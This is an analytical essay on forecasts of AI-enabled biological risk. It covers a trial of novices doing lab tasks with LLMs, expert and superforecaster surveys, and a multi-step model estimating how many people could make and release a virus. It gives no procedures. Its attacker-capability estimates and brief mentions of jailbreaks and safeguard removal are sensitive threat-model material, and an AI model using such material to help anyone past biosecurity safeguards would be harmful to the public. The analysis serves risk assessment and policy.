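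Wrong advice from LLMs is a better explanation for why they didn't help novices with cloning than for why so few novices succeeded at it. Only 14 of the 76 people in the internet group succeeded, and they had no chatbot.

### How much was hands-on skill?

The usual explanation for the novices' failures is that they lacked "tacit knowledge", skills that people learn through practice and find hard to write down. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) separates judgment that experts could put into words from muscle memory and from knowledge spread across a team. The VCT can cover only the first of these, so a model could do very well on it without being able to teach someone to handle a pipette.

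Biologists disagree about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing repeatedly. She says students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get pipetting right. Jia and colleagues argue that this treats easy and difficult skills as one barrier. They estimate that manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years. They also point out that thousands of high-school and university students learn basic laboratory skills every year, though most have teachers.

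The trial supports Jia and colleagues on the simplest skills. About 80% of participants passed the pipetting task, and more than half of those without LLMs grew cells, all without a teacher. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable cloning plan failed, as Olvera would expect, though some may have run out of time. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because a video can show movements that are hard to describe in text.

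The need for hands-on skill does not fully explain the results, because written advice evidently can help with some manual work. The trial's clearest gain from LLMs was in cell culture, which involves handling living cells and for which participants got usable step-by-step instructions from the models. There was no gain in cloning, which depends on analysing DNA sequences, even though LLMs should have helped most with computer work if hands-on skill were the whole explanation.

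Models of the same period could sometimes plan DNA work well. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which presents a benchmark of biology tasks that also require software skills, reports one demonstration in which a laboratory robot assembled DNA by following instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. In the computer study, novices scored 78% with LLMs and 17% without on the benchmark's task of designing DNA fragments. In the trial, only 33 of the 60 people who requested materials used the right DNA. The tasks were different and few people took the computer version, but the contrast suggests that the trial's novices weren't getting the best answers the models could produce.

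### Poor use of the tools

The people in the computer study were probably better at using LLMs than Active Site's participants were. Everyone who did the DNA design task could program, and some participants had experience testing models or writing prompts. Active Site gave its participants four hours of training. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image. A photograph is often the easiest way for a beginner to show what has gone wrong.

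The trial, however, offers little evidence that using LLMs more would have helped. Neither heavier use nor uploading more images clearly predicted success in cell culture, though the estimates are imprecise. Too few people succeeded at the harder tasks for the researchers to run the same analysis on them, so they couldn't check whether better use of LLMs would have helped with cloning, where it seems most likely to matter.

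Poor use and wrong advice are also hard to separate, because a model may give a wrong answer to a vague question that it would have answered correctly with more detail. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 handled poor prompts much less well than those of 2026. A novice might therefore get better advice from a 2026 model without writing better prompts. But no one has shown that better advice would lead to more successful experiments, and novices' ability to use AI may not keep up with improvements in the models. Righetti, writing for METR, lists teaching novices to get the most from new models as a problem for future trials.

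The age of the models can't explain why they did so much better on the test than in the laboratory, since the trial's novices could also use o3. Refusals don't explain it either, because the trial's models ran without safety classifiers, and in the computer study about 90% of participants with LLMs gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

The trial's small size can't explain a success rate so far below the forecasts. But the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from LLMs, so the forecasters may have been less wrong about how much LLMs would help than about how many novices would finish.

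### What could each group have known?

Parry and colleagues report what people predicted but not their reasons, so any account of why each group was wrong is conjecture.

Forecasters may have overestimated expert virologists in the first survey and novices in the second. If so, they could have made both errors while judging AI correctly. This explanation fits the virologists' forecast that 30% of novices would succeed without AI. It fits the superforecasters less well, since they were nearly right about novices without AI.

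Virologists may have been thinking of their own students, who chose the subject and have a supervisor nearby. The trial's novices worked alone and couldn't ask anyone for help. A 30% success rate might be reasonable for beginners with some supervision. Virologists may also underestimate the difficulty of tasks they have done hundreds of times.

The virologists expected AI to bring the smallest proportional improvement, which is consistent with thinking that written advice adds little to practice. But they also gave the highest forecasts, which is odd if they believed that laboratory skill comes mainly from apprenticeship.

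Superforecasters expected few novices to succeed. They may have started from how often people fail at long projects in an unfamiliar field, or they may tend to give low numbers, as they did for the AI benchmarks in 2022. They were no more sceptical about LLMs than the experts as a whole.

The high forecasts for laboratory work may also have been partly an overcorrection for the low forecasts on the written test. Between the two surveys, SecureBio announced that models were outscoring virologists. Some people in the later survey had probably seen that news and may have assumed that a model with such a high score would make a good laboratory assistant.

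## How much do they think AI uplift would raise the risk of an epidemic?

In the 2025 study, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the VCT. FRI says the superforecasters gave similar answers, but its summaries don't include their figures. FRI also says AI had already reached that level when the later survey began, yet the median respondent to that survey still put the risk at 0.3%. The median fell only to 0.2% when respondents learned that LLMs hadn't helped novices finish the laboratory tasks.

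The table gives medians from both surveys. The 2025 study's figures are for experts only, while the later survey's combine experts and superforecasters.

| Survey | Assumption | Median risk in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 study | None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| 2025 study | AI matches the best team on the VCT | 1.5% |
| 2025 study | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| 2025 study | The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |
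| Later survey | None, before the trial result | 0.3% |
| Later survey | None, after the trial result | 0.2% |
| Later survey | New trial: 5% of novices succeed with LLMs | 0.3% |
| Later survey | New trial: 25% succeed with LLMs, 5% without | 0.7% |
| Later survey | New trial: 50% succeed with LLMs | 1.3% |

At a constant risk of 0.3% a year, such an epidemic would happen about once every 330 years, and at 1.5%, about once every 67 years.

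### A test score and a virus

The median expert thought that a model's high score on the VCT, a written test, would imply slightly more risk than half of non-experts being able to make live influenza virus. These answers look the wrong way round, because the score would show only that a model can give good advice, whereas the influenza result would mean that a great many people had an ability that now takes years of training.

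The difference is small enough to be chance in a sample of 46. The influenza question was only about beginners, while a model that matches virologists might also help trained scientists. That could explain the difference, but not very convincingly, because any AI that could teach half of non-experts to make a virus would probably do very well on the VCT too.

The experts may have given about the same answer to any scenario in which AI had become alarmingly good at biology. Williams and colleagues found that the median expert gave 1.5% for several of the capabilities in the survey. Respondents to the later survey gave 1.3% if half of novices with LLMs completed the trial's three core tasks, which are much easier than making influenza virus from start to finish. Parry and colleagues report that most respondents expected success at the trial's tasks to go with the ability to make influenza.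 That would justify similar answers to those two questions, but not the same answer for a test score. The surveys are therefore better evidence that forecasters expect AI to raise the risk than of how much any one capability matters.

TIME's headline on the study said that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. But some of the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% may reflect faster AI progress in general rather than harm from this one ability, so removing virology knowledge from every model wouldn't necessarily bring the risk back to 0.3%. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* also describes this known flaw of conditional forecasts.

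Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, put it more carefully in TIME's article, saying that near-term AI capabilities "could meaningfully increase the risk".

### Who answered

The experts in the 2025 study may not represent their field. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that FRI invited about 1,500 experts and only 46 (3%) finished. FRI had told them to expect five to 15 hours of work. People who think AI might cause an epidemic are probably more willing to spend that long on the subject, and they would also tend to estimate a larger increase in risk from AI. The low response rate is therefore a greater problem for the 1.5% estimate than for the baseline, which the later survey reproduced with a different mix of respondents.

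The post prefers a 2026 survey by Sabra and colleagues, in which 13 of 25 invited biosecurity experts took part. The participants were seriously concerned about engineered pathogens, but slightly more concerned about natural ones. That response rate is much better, but 13 people is too small a sample to show much about a whole field.

### What safeguards would do

FRI also asked how much two kinds of safeguard would help if AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus. The first would require developers to keep the most advanced models' weights private and guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer questions it should refuse. The second would legally require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA in major economies to screen their customers and orders.

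With both safeguards in place, the median expert's estimate for the 50% scenario fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removes about 90% of the increase over the baseline. Williams and colleagues report that together the safeguards also brought the estimated risk close to the baseline in the 10% scenario.

Part of this reduction may come from how FRI set up the question. Respondents had to assume that AI had made half of non-experts capable of producing a virus, and then that the same AI had strong protections against misuse. Some probably reasoned that if the models refused to help, most of those people would lose the ability again. In that case, the safeguards would undo the first assumption rather than reduce the risk in a world where it was true. Screening, by contrast, can stop someone who already knows how to make a virus from getting the materials.

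The estimate also depends on rules that didn't exist when the study came out. TIME noted in July 2025 that the law did not require synthesis companies to screen ordered sequences. Open-weight models now outperform most virologists on SecureBio's tests, so a rule that covered only future models would leave those in circulation.

The 0.4% figure includes laboratory accidents unrelated to AI, although TIME described it as the risk of an "AI-enabled pandemic". Safeguards on AI can't reduce that part of the risk, which may be one reason the estimate didn't fall further.

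### How much the trial mattered

The later survey asked people to imagine that Active Site had repeated its trial in 2026 with newer models. The median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of novices succeeded with LLMs, 0.7% if 25% succeeded with LLMs and 5% without, and 1.3% if 50% succeeded with LLMs. A fivefold increase in novices' success with LLMs slightly more than doubled the estimated risk, and a tenfold increase slightly more than quadrupled it.

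These medians lie close to a straight line, with each extra ten percentage points of success adding about 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk. Extending the line down to a trial in which nobody succeeded gives a risk of about 0.2%. This is a rough calculation from three medians, but it suggests that forecasters thought most of the present risk had little to do with novices. That risk could come from laboratory accidents, states or trained scientists.

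More skill may not bring a proportional increase in attacks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon". The comparison is imperfect because people who spend years on a doctorate may be less likely to want to kill strangers than the much larger group AI could help.

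Estimates of the risk fell only slightly after the trial's disappointing result, as would be expected if novices account for only a small part of the risk. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate after learning the result, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. If those who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Forecasts of how many novices could make a virus from start to finish fell much more than forecasts of outbreak risk.

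Six of the 15 respondents who had predicted the trial most accurately lowered their estimates, as did 20 of the other 50, which is 40% of each group. The median among the most accurate 15 fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Even they had mostly expected LLMs to help more than the LLMs did, so they had some reason to lower their estimates. But they should have had less to learn from the trial than the others, so the equal shares suggest that people didn't adjust their estimates in proportion to how wrong they had been.

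The fall in the overall median from 0.3% to 0.2% is weak evidence by itself that the trial had an effect. The text of FRI's post gives 0.3% as the median first estimate for all 77 respondents, but a footnote seems to give 0.2% for all 77 and 0.3% for the 65 who answered twice. If the footnote is right, leaving out the 12 people who didn't answer twice changed the median as much as the trial did. The number of people who lowered their estimates is better evidence of an effect.

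### The disagreement within the groups

All these changes are small compared with the differences between individuals. In the first round of the later survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. If each outbreak killed 100,000 people, the lower figure would mean an average of five deaths a year and the higher one 1,000. A government could reasonably ignore the problem if it believed the lower figure, but would have grounds to spend a lot of money on it if it believed the higher one.

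Even the respondents who were most accurate on the trial disagreed widely about the risk. The 15 most accurate had a median of 0.18%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. The top of that range is more than 70 times the bottom, while their median is within a factor of two of the whole sample's. Ten of the 15 were superforecasters, so their median is weak evidence that superforecasters gave slightly lower estimates, though being a superforecaster would still be a poor guide to any one person's answer.

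FRI hasn't explained why individuals disagreed so much. One possible reason is that the event includes accidents, and people disagree about how often past outbreaks came from laboratories. Someone who believes that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory might think 1% a year was conservative, because that disaster was recent and far larger than the question requires. Someone who considers only confirmed laboratory outbreaks might give a much lower number, even if the two agreed completely about AI.

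The answers were much closer together in the second survey. Parry and colleagues think this was because respondents had seen both the trial result and each other's forecasts. The trial result is evidence about the world, but someone with an unusual view may abandon it just because others' forecasts differ. The British COVID-19 experts gave ranges that were too narrow, and a group whose forecasts are too close together can make the same mistake. Showing the trial result to half the respondents and the forecasts to the other half would have separated the two effects.

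### What a consistent forecaster must believe

Because a baseline already allows for the condition coming true, the 2025 medians limit how likely a consistent person could have thought it was. If *b* is her baseline, *p* the chance she gives AI of matching the virologists, *c* her risk estimate if it does and *d* her risk estimate if it doesn't, then

b = p × c + (1 − p) × d.

With the medians from the 2025 study, *b* is 0.3% and *c* is 1.5%. Since *d* can't be negative, *p* × 1.5% can't exceed 0.3%, and *p* can't exceed 20%. Even that requires her to believe there would be no risk at all if AI failed to match the virologists. If she allows for laboratory accidents and attacks without AI, the highest chance she can give is lower:

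| Risk if AI doesn't match the virologists | Chance that it does |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 14% |
| 0.2% | 8% |
| 0.25% | 4% |

The condition in the 2025 study was a result in the first quarter of 2026. Suppose a forecaster in January 2025 gave AI an even chance of matching the virologists by the start of 2031, with the same chance each month. She would have put the chance of it happening by the end of March 2026 at about 13%, and her estimate of the risk if it didn't would be about 0.11%. The medians could therefore describe one person with consistent beliefs, who thought that AI probably wouldn't match the virologists in time, and that the risk would be more than ten times as high if it did than if it didn't.

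### Why medians can break the rule

The rule applies to each person's answers, and a group's medians may come from different people. Imagine a panel of three:

| Forecaster | Chance AI matches the virologists | Risk if it does | Risk if it doesn't | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.22% |
| Ben | 10% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.33% |
| Chloe | 50% | 3% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Median | 50% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.33% |

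Each of the three is consistent, but a single person who gave AI a 50% chance of matching the virologists and put the conditional risk at 1.5% would need a baseline of at least 0.75%, more than twice the panel's median. Ana thinks AI will probably match the virologists but that this won't matter much, while Ben thinks it would matter a lot but probably won't happen. The median chance is Chloe's, and the median baseline is Ben's. Whether a panel's medians obey the rule therefore doesn't prove whether its members were consistent.

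However, this can't explain why the later estimate stayed at 0.3%. If AI matches the virologists and all three forecasters update as they predicted, their new estimates are 0.3%, 1.5% and 3%. The median is then 1.5%, the same as the median of their conditional forecasts. The two medians would match for any panel whose members all updated as they had predicted.

### Why the estimate stayed at 0.3%

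The later survey began in August 2025 at the earliest, at least four months after OpenAI released o3. If FRI is right that o3 could match the best team, respondents who agreed with the experts in the 2025 study should have given about 1.5%.

Different people answered the two surveys, but chance differences between the two groups can't explain the whole gap. Three quarters of the 77 later respondents gave 1% or less, which would be almost impossible if they had come from a population whose median was 1.5%. The larger share of superforecasters in the later survey (39%, compared with 32%) doesn't explain the gap either, since FRI says superforecasters and experts gave similar answers in the 2025 study. The later respondents could still have been more sceptical about AI from the start in some way that FRI didn't measure.

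The two surveys also defined the event differently. In the 2025 study it was an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people, while in the later one it was an outbreak that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The later definition includes nearly everything in the first, plus expensive but less deadly outbreaks. That should have made the later estimate higher, so the change in wording makes the gap harder to explain.

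Safeguards could explain some of the difference. When TIME reported on the 2025 study, Anthropic had already introduced extra protections against biological misuse with a new model, and respondents may have expected governments to require DNA screening by 2028. With full safeguards, the experts' estimate was 0.4%, close to the later median. But those safeguards included a ban on open-weight versions of the most advanced models, and no such ban was in place. The experts in the 2025 study may also have already factored some new protections by 2028 into their 1.5% estimate.

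Some respondents probably didn't know that AI had passed the milestone. SecureBio's announcement in April 2025 was about individual virologists, and the comparison with teams became public with FRI's study in July. A virologist or superforecaster who didn't follow the subject could easily have still not heard about it a month or two later. But this would explain the median by itself only if about half the respondents hadn't heard. That is possible, but the sample also included 30 biosecurity experts, who were more likely than most people to know.

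The remaining explanation is that conditional answers overstate how much people will change their forecasts. Asking survey respondents how each of thirteen new capabilities would affect the risk encourages them to say that the capabilities matter. They picture one alarming development and consider little else. When it happens, they also consider what they had left out. They may notice, for example, that chatbots seem much the same as they did a month earlier and that nobody has used one to start an epidemic.

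A forecaster may also learn why AI reached the milestone. In early 2025, many forecasters probably pictured a model good enough to match an excellent team of virologists. If AI instead reached the milestone partly because the virologists scored lower than expected, the result is less worrying than what they had imagined. A careful forecaster would have allowed for both possibilities in her conditional answer, but it's easy to think only of the first.

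The later survey may contain a second example of the same problem. Before the trial result, the median respondent expected 27% of novices to succeed with LLMs and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 0.7% on the assumption that 25% succeeded in a new trial, but people who already expected about that much success should have included most of that risk in their baseline. It is unclear from FRI's post which of the two surveys the 0.7% comes from. By the second, respondents expected only 7% to succeed, which would remove the conflict. The imagined trial also had a larger gap between novices with and without LLMs than most people had predicted for the real one. Still, if the 0.7% comes from the first survey, the same people answered both questions at the same time, so different respondents and missed news can't explain the difference.

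By the second survey, the trial result was a better reason for a low estimate. Someone who had raised her estimate to 1.5% because of the VCT could then have lowered it again, but that doesn't explain the 0.3% estimate made before the result.

Unawareness and overstated conditional answers seem the most likely explanations, but the surveys don't establish how much each contributed. The size of each effect matters for how researchers use conditional forecasts. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes an FRI method in which experts link forecasting questions in a simplified Bayesian network, a diagram of how the answer to one question changes the probability of another. The researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions about AI risk. A question is useful in this method if its answer would change people's estimates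 a lot. If people greatly overstate how much their estimates would change, the method will pick out questions whose answers change few minds.

FRI told TIME that it planned to resurvey the experts from the 2025 study to see whether their estimates had risen as they had predicted. Surveying the same people would rule out a change of respondents as the explanation for the gap. If FRI also told half of them about the VCT result before asking for a new estimate, it could measure how much of the gap came from people not knowing about that result.

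## Do the groups disagree when the risk is broken into steps?

The groups disagree a little, but much less than individuals within each group do. In spring 2025, six experts and five superforecasters reviewed a model that Righetti (2025) built for GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy, in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. They estimated each step that leads to an epidemic started by a lone attacker. Their combined median was a yearly risk of 0.1%, or 0.6% if AI could coach novices through both the laboratory work and the planning. They mostly agreed with Righetti and with each other, but this is less impressive because they read his estimates before giving their own.

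### Six numbers multiplied together

The model defines a lone attacker as one person or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. It defines an epidemic as one that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Unlike FRI's estimates of the whole risk, the model leaves out laboratory accidents and state weapons programmes, but it includes smaller epidemics than FRI does.

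The model multiplies six numbers:

- how many people have the education and money to make an attempt
- what share of them could make a virus in a working laboratory
- what share of those would also get past real-world obstacles, such as DNA screening and the police
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely a released virus is to cause an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

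Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject, and everyone else. His rounded inputs vary slightly from table to table, and the ones below come from his detailed tables.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
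| Would get past obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Capable people (product) | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| Would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attacks per year (product) | 0.0059 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 |

The last row adds up to about 0.0077 attacks a year, or one every 130 years. He gives a released virus a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, so the yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.15%, the same as his published estimate.

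In his summary tables, he labels the share who get past obstacles as the share who would be "caught or stopped". But he defines it in the text as a success rate, and gives biology PhDs the higher figure because they seem better able to get past screening. The number of capable people also fits a success rate better. It comes to 97,500 in the table above, close to the 89,000 he reports, but would be more than 230,000 if the percentages were the shares stopped. The final risk can't show which reading is right, because it would be about 0.17% on the wrong one.

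Multiplying 0.15% by his average toll of 2.5 million deaths gives about 3,800 expected deaths a year, but he reports 2,000, the median of many simulations. A few enormous epidemics raise the mean far above the median. If the simulated results follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), their mean is about 9,000 deaths a year. The mean should matter more to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention.

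Righetti assumes that biology PhDs are ten times as likely to try as other science graduates, so they account for about three quarters of the risk even though they are a fifth of the capable people.

### What changes with AI

His main AI scenario assumes that AI has crossed two thresholds. The first is a trial finding that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. The second is a trial finding that AI helps such graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates "satisfactory". Models from mid-2025 were probably well short of the first threshold, since the Active Site trial found no increase in the number of novices who completed three easier tasks.

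In this scenario, the share with the laboratory skill rises to 40% among biology PhDs, 11% among science graduates and 1% among everyone else. He also assumes that people without biology PhDs would be twice as likely to try, because better odds would attract them. The same multiplication then gives 1.1%, close to his published 1.0%.

Without the assumption that more people would try, the estimate is about 0.7%. Nearly half of the increase therefore depends on a guess about motives, which can't be checked by testing an AI model.

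Small choices also affect the estimate more in this scenario than in the baseline. Righetti writes that he raised the less expert groups' success rate against real-world obstacles to 50%, reasoning that anyone who can make a virus is probably unusually capable, but his tables use 26% or 33%. At 50%, the baseline risk would be almost unchanged at 0.19%, but the risk with AI would be about 2%.

### What the reviewers estimated

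The table gives medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Yearly risk, baseline | Yearly risk with AI | Deaths a year, baseline | Deaths a year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
| The six experts | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

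Judging from the other rows, the superforecasters' baseline median must have been 0.1% or lower, because the experts' median was above the median for all 11 reviewers. In 2022, superforecasters also gave lower figures than experts for most engineered-pathogen risks. With AI, the experts' median is the same as the overall median, so there is no clear sign of a gap between the groups.

The experts were less certain about deaths than the superforecasters were. The top of the experts' baseline range was about 4,000 times the bottom. By the same reasoning, the top of the superforecasters' range was at most about 700 times the bottom.

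The experts' median forecasts were that AI would triple the risk of an epidemic but raise expected deaths by only 40%. The two medians may come from different people, but the experts may also have expected epidemics caused by novices to be milder. One reviewer expected biology PhDs to be able to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as science graduates, and AI in this model mostly adds attackers who aren't biologists.

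### Where the groups differed

The superforecasters differed from Righetti on two steps where he notes no such difference for the experts. They estimated that 60 to 250 million people outside science had the means to make an attempt, fewer than his 100 to 400 million. They also thought more people would try, with a range for science graduates of 0.01 to 1 per million each year, about three times his.

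The superforecasters gave higher figures for intent, yet their baseline was no higher than the experts'. They may have given lower figures for other steps. The survey also showed reviewers the overall estimate their inputs implied and let them enter a different one, so some may have lowered it.

On two other steps, both groups differed from him in the same direction. They thought people without science degrees would be less likely to get past real-world obstacles than he had estimated. The experts' estimates ranged from 5.5% to 40%, and his from 10% to 70%. Both groups also thought the chance of an epidemic depended on who had made the virus, while he used 20% for everyone.

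He lists no notable difference between the groups on laboratory skill, even though biologists should have the biggest advantage there. Individuals disagreed far more than the groups did. In several cases, two reviewers' 90% ranges for the same number didn't overlap.

### Who is best placed to judge each step?

The steps call for different kinds of knowledge, and some of the numbers are much less certain than others. The middle column shows the top of Righetti's 90% range divided by the bottom, using the widest range he gives for each step.

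| Step | Top of range ÷ bottom | Most useful knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 10 | Education and income statistics |
| Laboratory skill | 40 | Wet-lab biology, and AI if it changes the skill |
| Getting past obstacles | 7 | DNA screening and policing |
| Trying | 100 | Terrorism research and intelligence |
| Causing an epidemic | 4 | Virology and epidemiology |
| Deaths | 100 | Epidemiology and the history of pandemics |

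A careful generalist can estimate the number of people as well as anyone. For example, one reviewer objected to leaving out people over 65, an objection that requires no knowledge of biology.

Biologists disagree widely about laboratory skill, even though they should be better at judging it. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports two experts' estimates of how many Americans could misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities alone. Michael Montague, a biosecurity researcher, put the number at 40 to 70, partly because he thought one laboratory step was much harder. Righetti's figures imply roughly 5,600 capable biology PhDs in the United States, close to Sharkey's estimate and about 100 times Montague's. The three counts don't cover exactly the same people, but the gap between Sharkey and Montague is far larger than any that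 Righetti reports between the two groups of reviewers.

Laboratory trials may now be a better guide than either group. The virologists who forecast the Active Site trial expected more than four times as many novices to succeed without AI as actually did.

Access to unpublished results may affect estimates of real-world obstacles more than profession does. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study also asked about individual steps. The median expert thought only 10% of science graduates could get the necessary genetic material even if the law did not require companies to screen orders. But a large cluster of experts gave far higher figures, and some cited private tests of the screening.

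That larger survey also asked whether a virus design capable of causing an epidemic already exists. Experts and superforecasters each split into two camps. Righetti gave these answers little weight, partly because some respondents had misread the question, and relied heavily on private conversations with experts. His range for the chance of an epidemic, 10% to 40%, is the narrowest of the six, which looks too confident given how divided both groups were.

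Knowledge of AI matters mainly for judging how much the laboratory and planning steps will change. Reviewers largely avoided that problem because, in the scenario, AI has already crossed both thresholds, so they didn't have to predict whether or when it would. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that either group can forecast AI.

### Why so few people try

Most of the experts had no special knowledge of intent. Only one of the six, Gary Ackerman, has a listed post in terrorism research. Four reviewers thought people with technical degrees were less likely to become violent extremists, while two argued the opposite. The intent step also has a large effect on the result. If biology PhDs were no more likely to attempt an attack than other science graduates, the baseline risk would fall from 0.15% to about 0.05%. But the suspect in the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the 2001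 anthrax letters, was an anthrax researcher.

Righetti had very little data for this step. From case studies, he judged that about two people with science degrees might have pursued an epidemic in the past 30 years if they could have, or roughly 0.01 per million people a year. He also considered assassination attempts on US presidents, at about 0.1 per million. His estimate for science graduates, 0.03, is almost exactly halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale.

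Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience about why attacks are so rare. Two of their reasons came up in the XPT too, namely that biological weapons are hard to make and can't be aimed. An attacker also can't control when a virus spreads, and vaccinating one's own side first would be hard to hide. For almost any practical purpose, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, quicker and more predictable. Transformer raises a similar doubt about whether a typical American mass shooter, with no particular expertise, would choose a bioweapon over bullets.

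These reasons support a very low rate of attempts, but they apply best to people with a practical aim. Al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person, perhaps because an epidemic could kill their own supporters. Lone attackers have fewer allies to protect, and some may want to kill indiscriminately. The model is about these rare people, and the practitioners' argument is little help in estimating how many of them there are.

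The argument is more useful against the assumption that AI would double the rate of attempts. Olvera points out that AI also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so it may not make a virus more attractive by comparison. Three reviewers also had doubts about raising the rate, and one called it "too speculative".

The assumption is plausible, though. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed several times to make biological agents, then gave up and made sarin gas. That fits the practitioners' view that attackers settle for whatever works, but it also suggests that the cult might have persisted with biology if AI had helped it succeed.

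The practitioners are mainly experts in laboratory work, and they may not know about every attempt. Public records show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it. If they are right, officials with access to unpublished cases could improve this estimate more than biologists or superforecasters could.

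### How much is the agreement worth?

Anchoring is a serious problem. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, and all 11 reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning. They later saw each other's answers and could revise their own. Both steps would pull the two groups towards the same figures and hide differences between them. Righetti acknowledges the trade-off that reviewers who haven't read the evidence may be less anchored but also less informed.

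Reviewers made quick guesses about the number of capable people and the risk of an attack before they read the evidence for each step. Comparing these guesses with their final estimates would show how much the draft changed their views, but his discussion of the results covers only the later estimates.

FRI's larger survey is a partial check on his figures, because its respondents hadn't seen them. Their baseline of 0.3% included laboratory accidents, so it is compatible with his 0.15%. But the two exercises are not fully independent, because he used some of the survey's answers when choosing his inputs, and FRI recommended the five superforecasters for their good answers to it.

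Eleven people are also too few to show whether the groups differ. By a rough calculation, if two random groups of six and five were drawn from the people who forecast outbreak risk before learning the Active Site result, their medians would typically differ by a factor of about six, because the individual forecasts varied so widely. The reviewers' medians were much closer than that, which suggests that the shared draft, and perhaps the shared evidence, had made their estimates more alike.

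Multiplying the estimates also compounds their errors. If each of the five numbers that determine the risk of an epidemic could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of 243. Independent errors partly cancel, so the likely error is closer to a factor of 12. In Righetti's figures for biology PhDs, the share who would try accounts for about 60% of the uncertainty in the risk (measured as variance on a logarithmic scale), so better estimates of laboratory skill would narrow the range only slightly.

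But the errors may not be independent. Someone who has managed to make a virus is probably more determined and competent than average, and so more likely to get past the remaining obstacles. A reviewer who forgets this at each step will underestimate the risk. The instructions warned about this, but one reviewer found the laboratory and real-world steps "too intertwined" to separate, and five doubted that the real-world step was useful to estimate. Another reviewer wrote, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

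## Can generalists combine knowledge of AI and biology into one estimate?

Generalists can produce a single estimate, but nobody has shown that it would be more accurate than a simple median of specialists' estimates. Most studies have asked superforecasters and experts the same questions and compared their answers, which tests whether generalists can do without specialists. A government would more likely want a generalist who could use specialists' knowledge, but there is very little evidence on how well anyone does that.

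### Three jobs

Suppose officials want to know what share of novices would complete the Active Site tasks with next year's AI models. They appoint an integrator, a person or panel that combines evidence from several specialties into one probability. The integrator could do any of three jobs.

A generalist could read whatever is public and make her own estimate, or she could collect estimates from AI researchers and virologists and decide how much weight to give each. If the AI researchers say 30% and the virologists say 8%, she has to judge which group understands the question better and whether both have missed something.

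She could also ask each group only about its own subject and combine the answers. Say the AI researchers give a 30% chance that next year's models will reliably produce workable cloning plans, and the biologists expect 15% of novices to finish if the models can do this and 6% if they can't. Her estimate would be 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 6% = 8.7%. Averaging the answers wouldn't help, because the two groups answered different questions. She also has to make sure that both groups mean the same thing by "reliably".

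Existing studies have mostly tested the first job, as Parry and colleagues did with their survey on the trial. Their follow-up came closer to testing the second, because respondents had seen each other's forecasts. But the new estimates of outbreak risk were for 2028, so nobody can tell yet whether they are more accurate than the earlier ones.

Superforecasters in the XPT also heard experts' arguments before making their final forecasts, except on the most serious pathogen questions. But they could ignore those arguments, and because the accuracy results compare superforecasters with experts, they don't show how well the same people forecast with and without experts' help.

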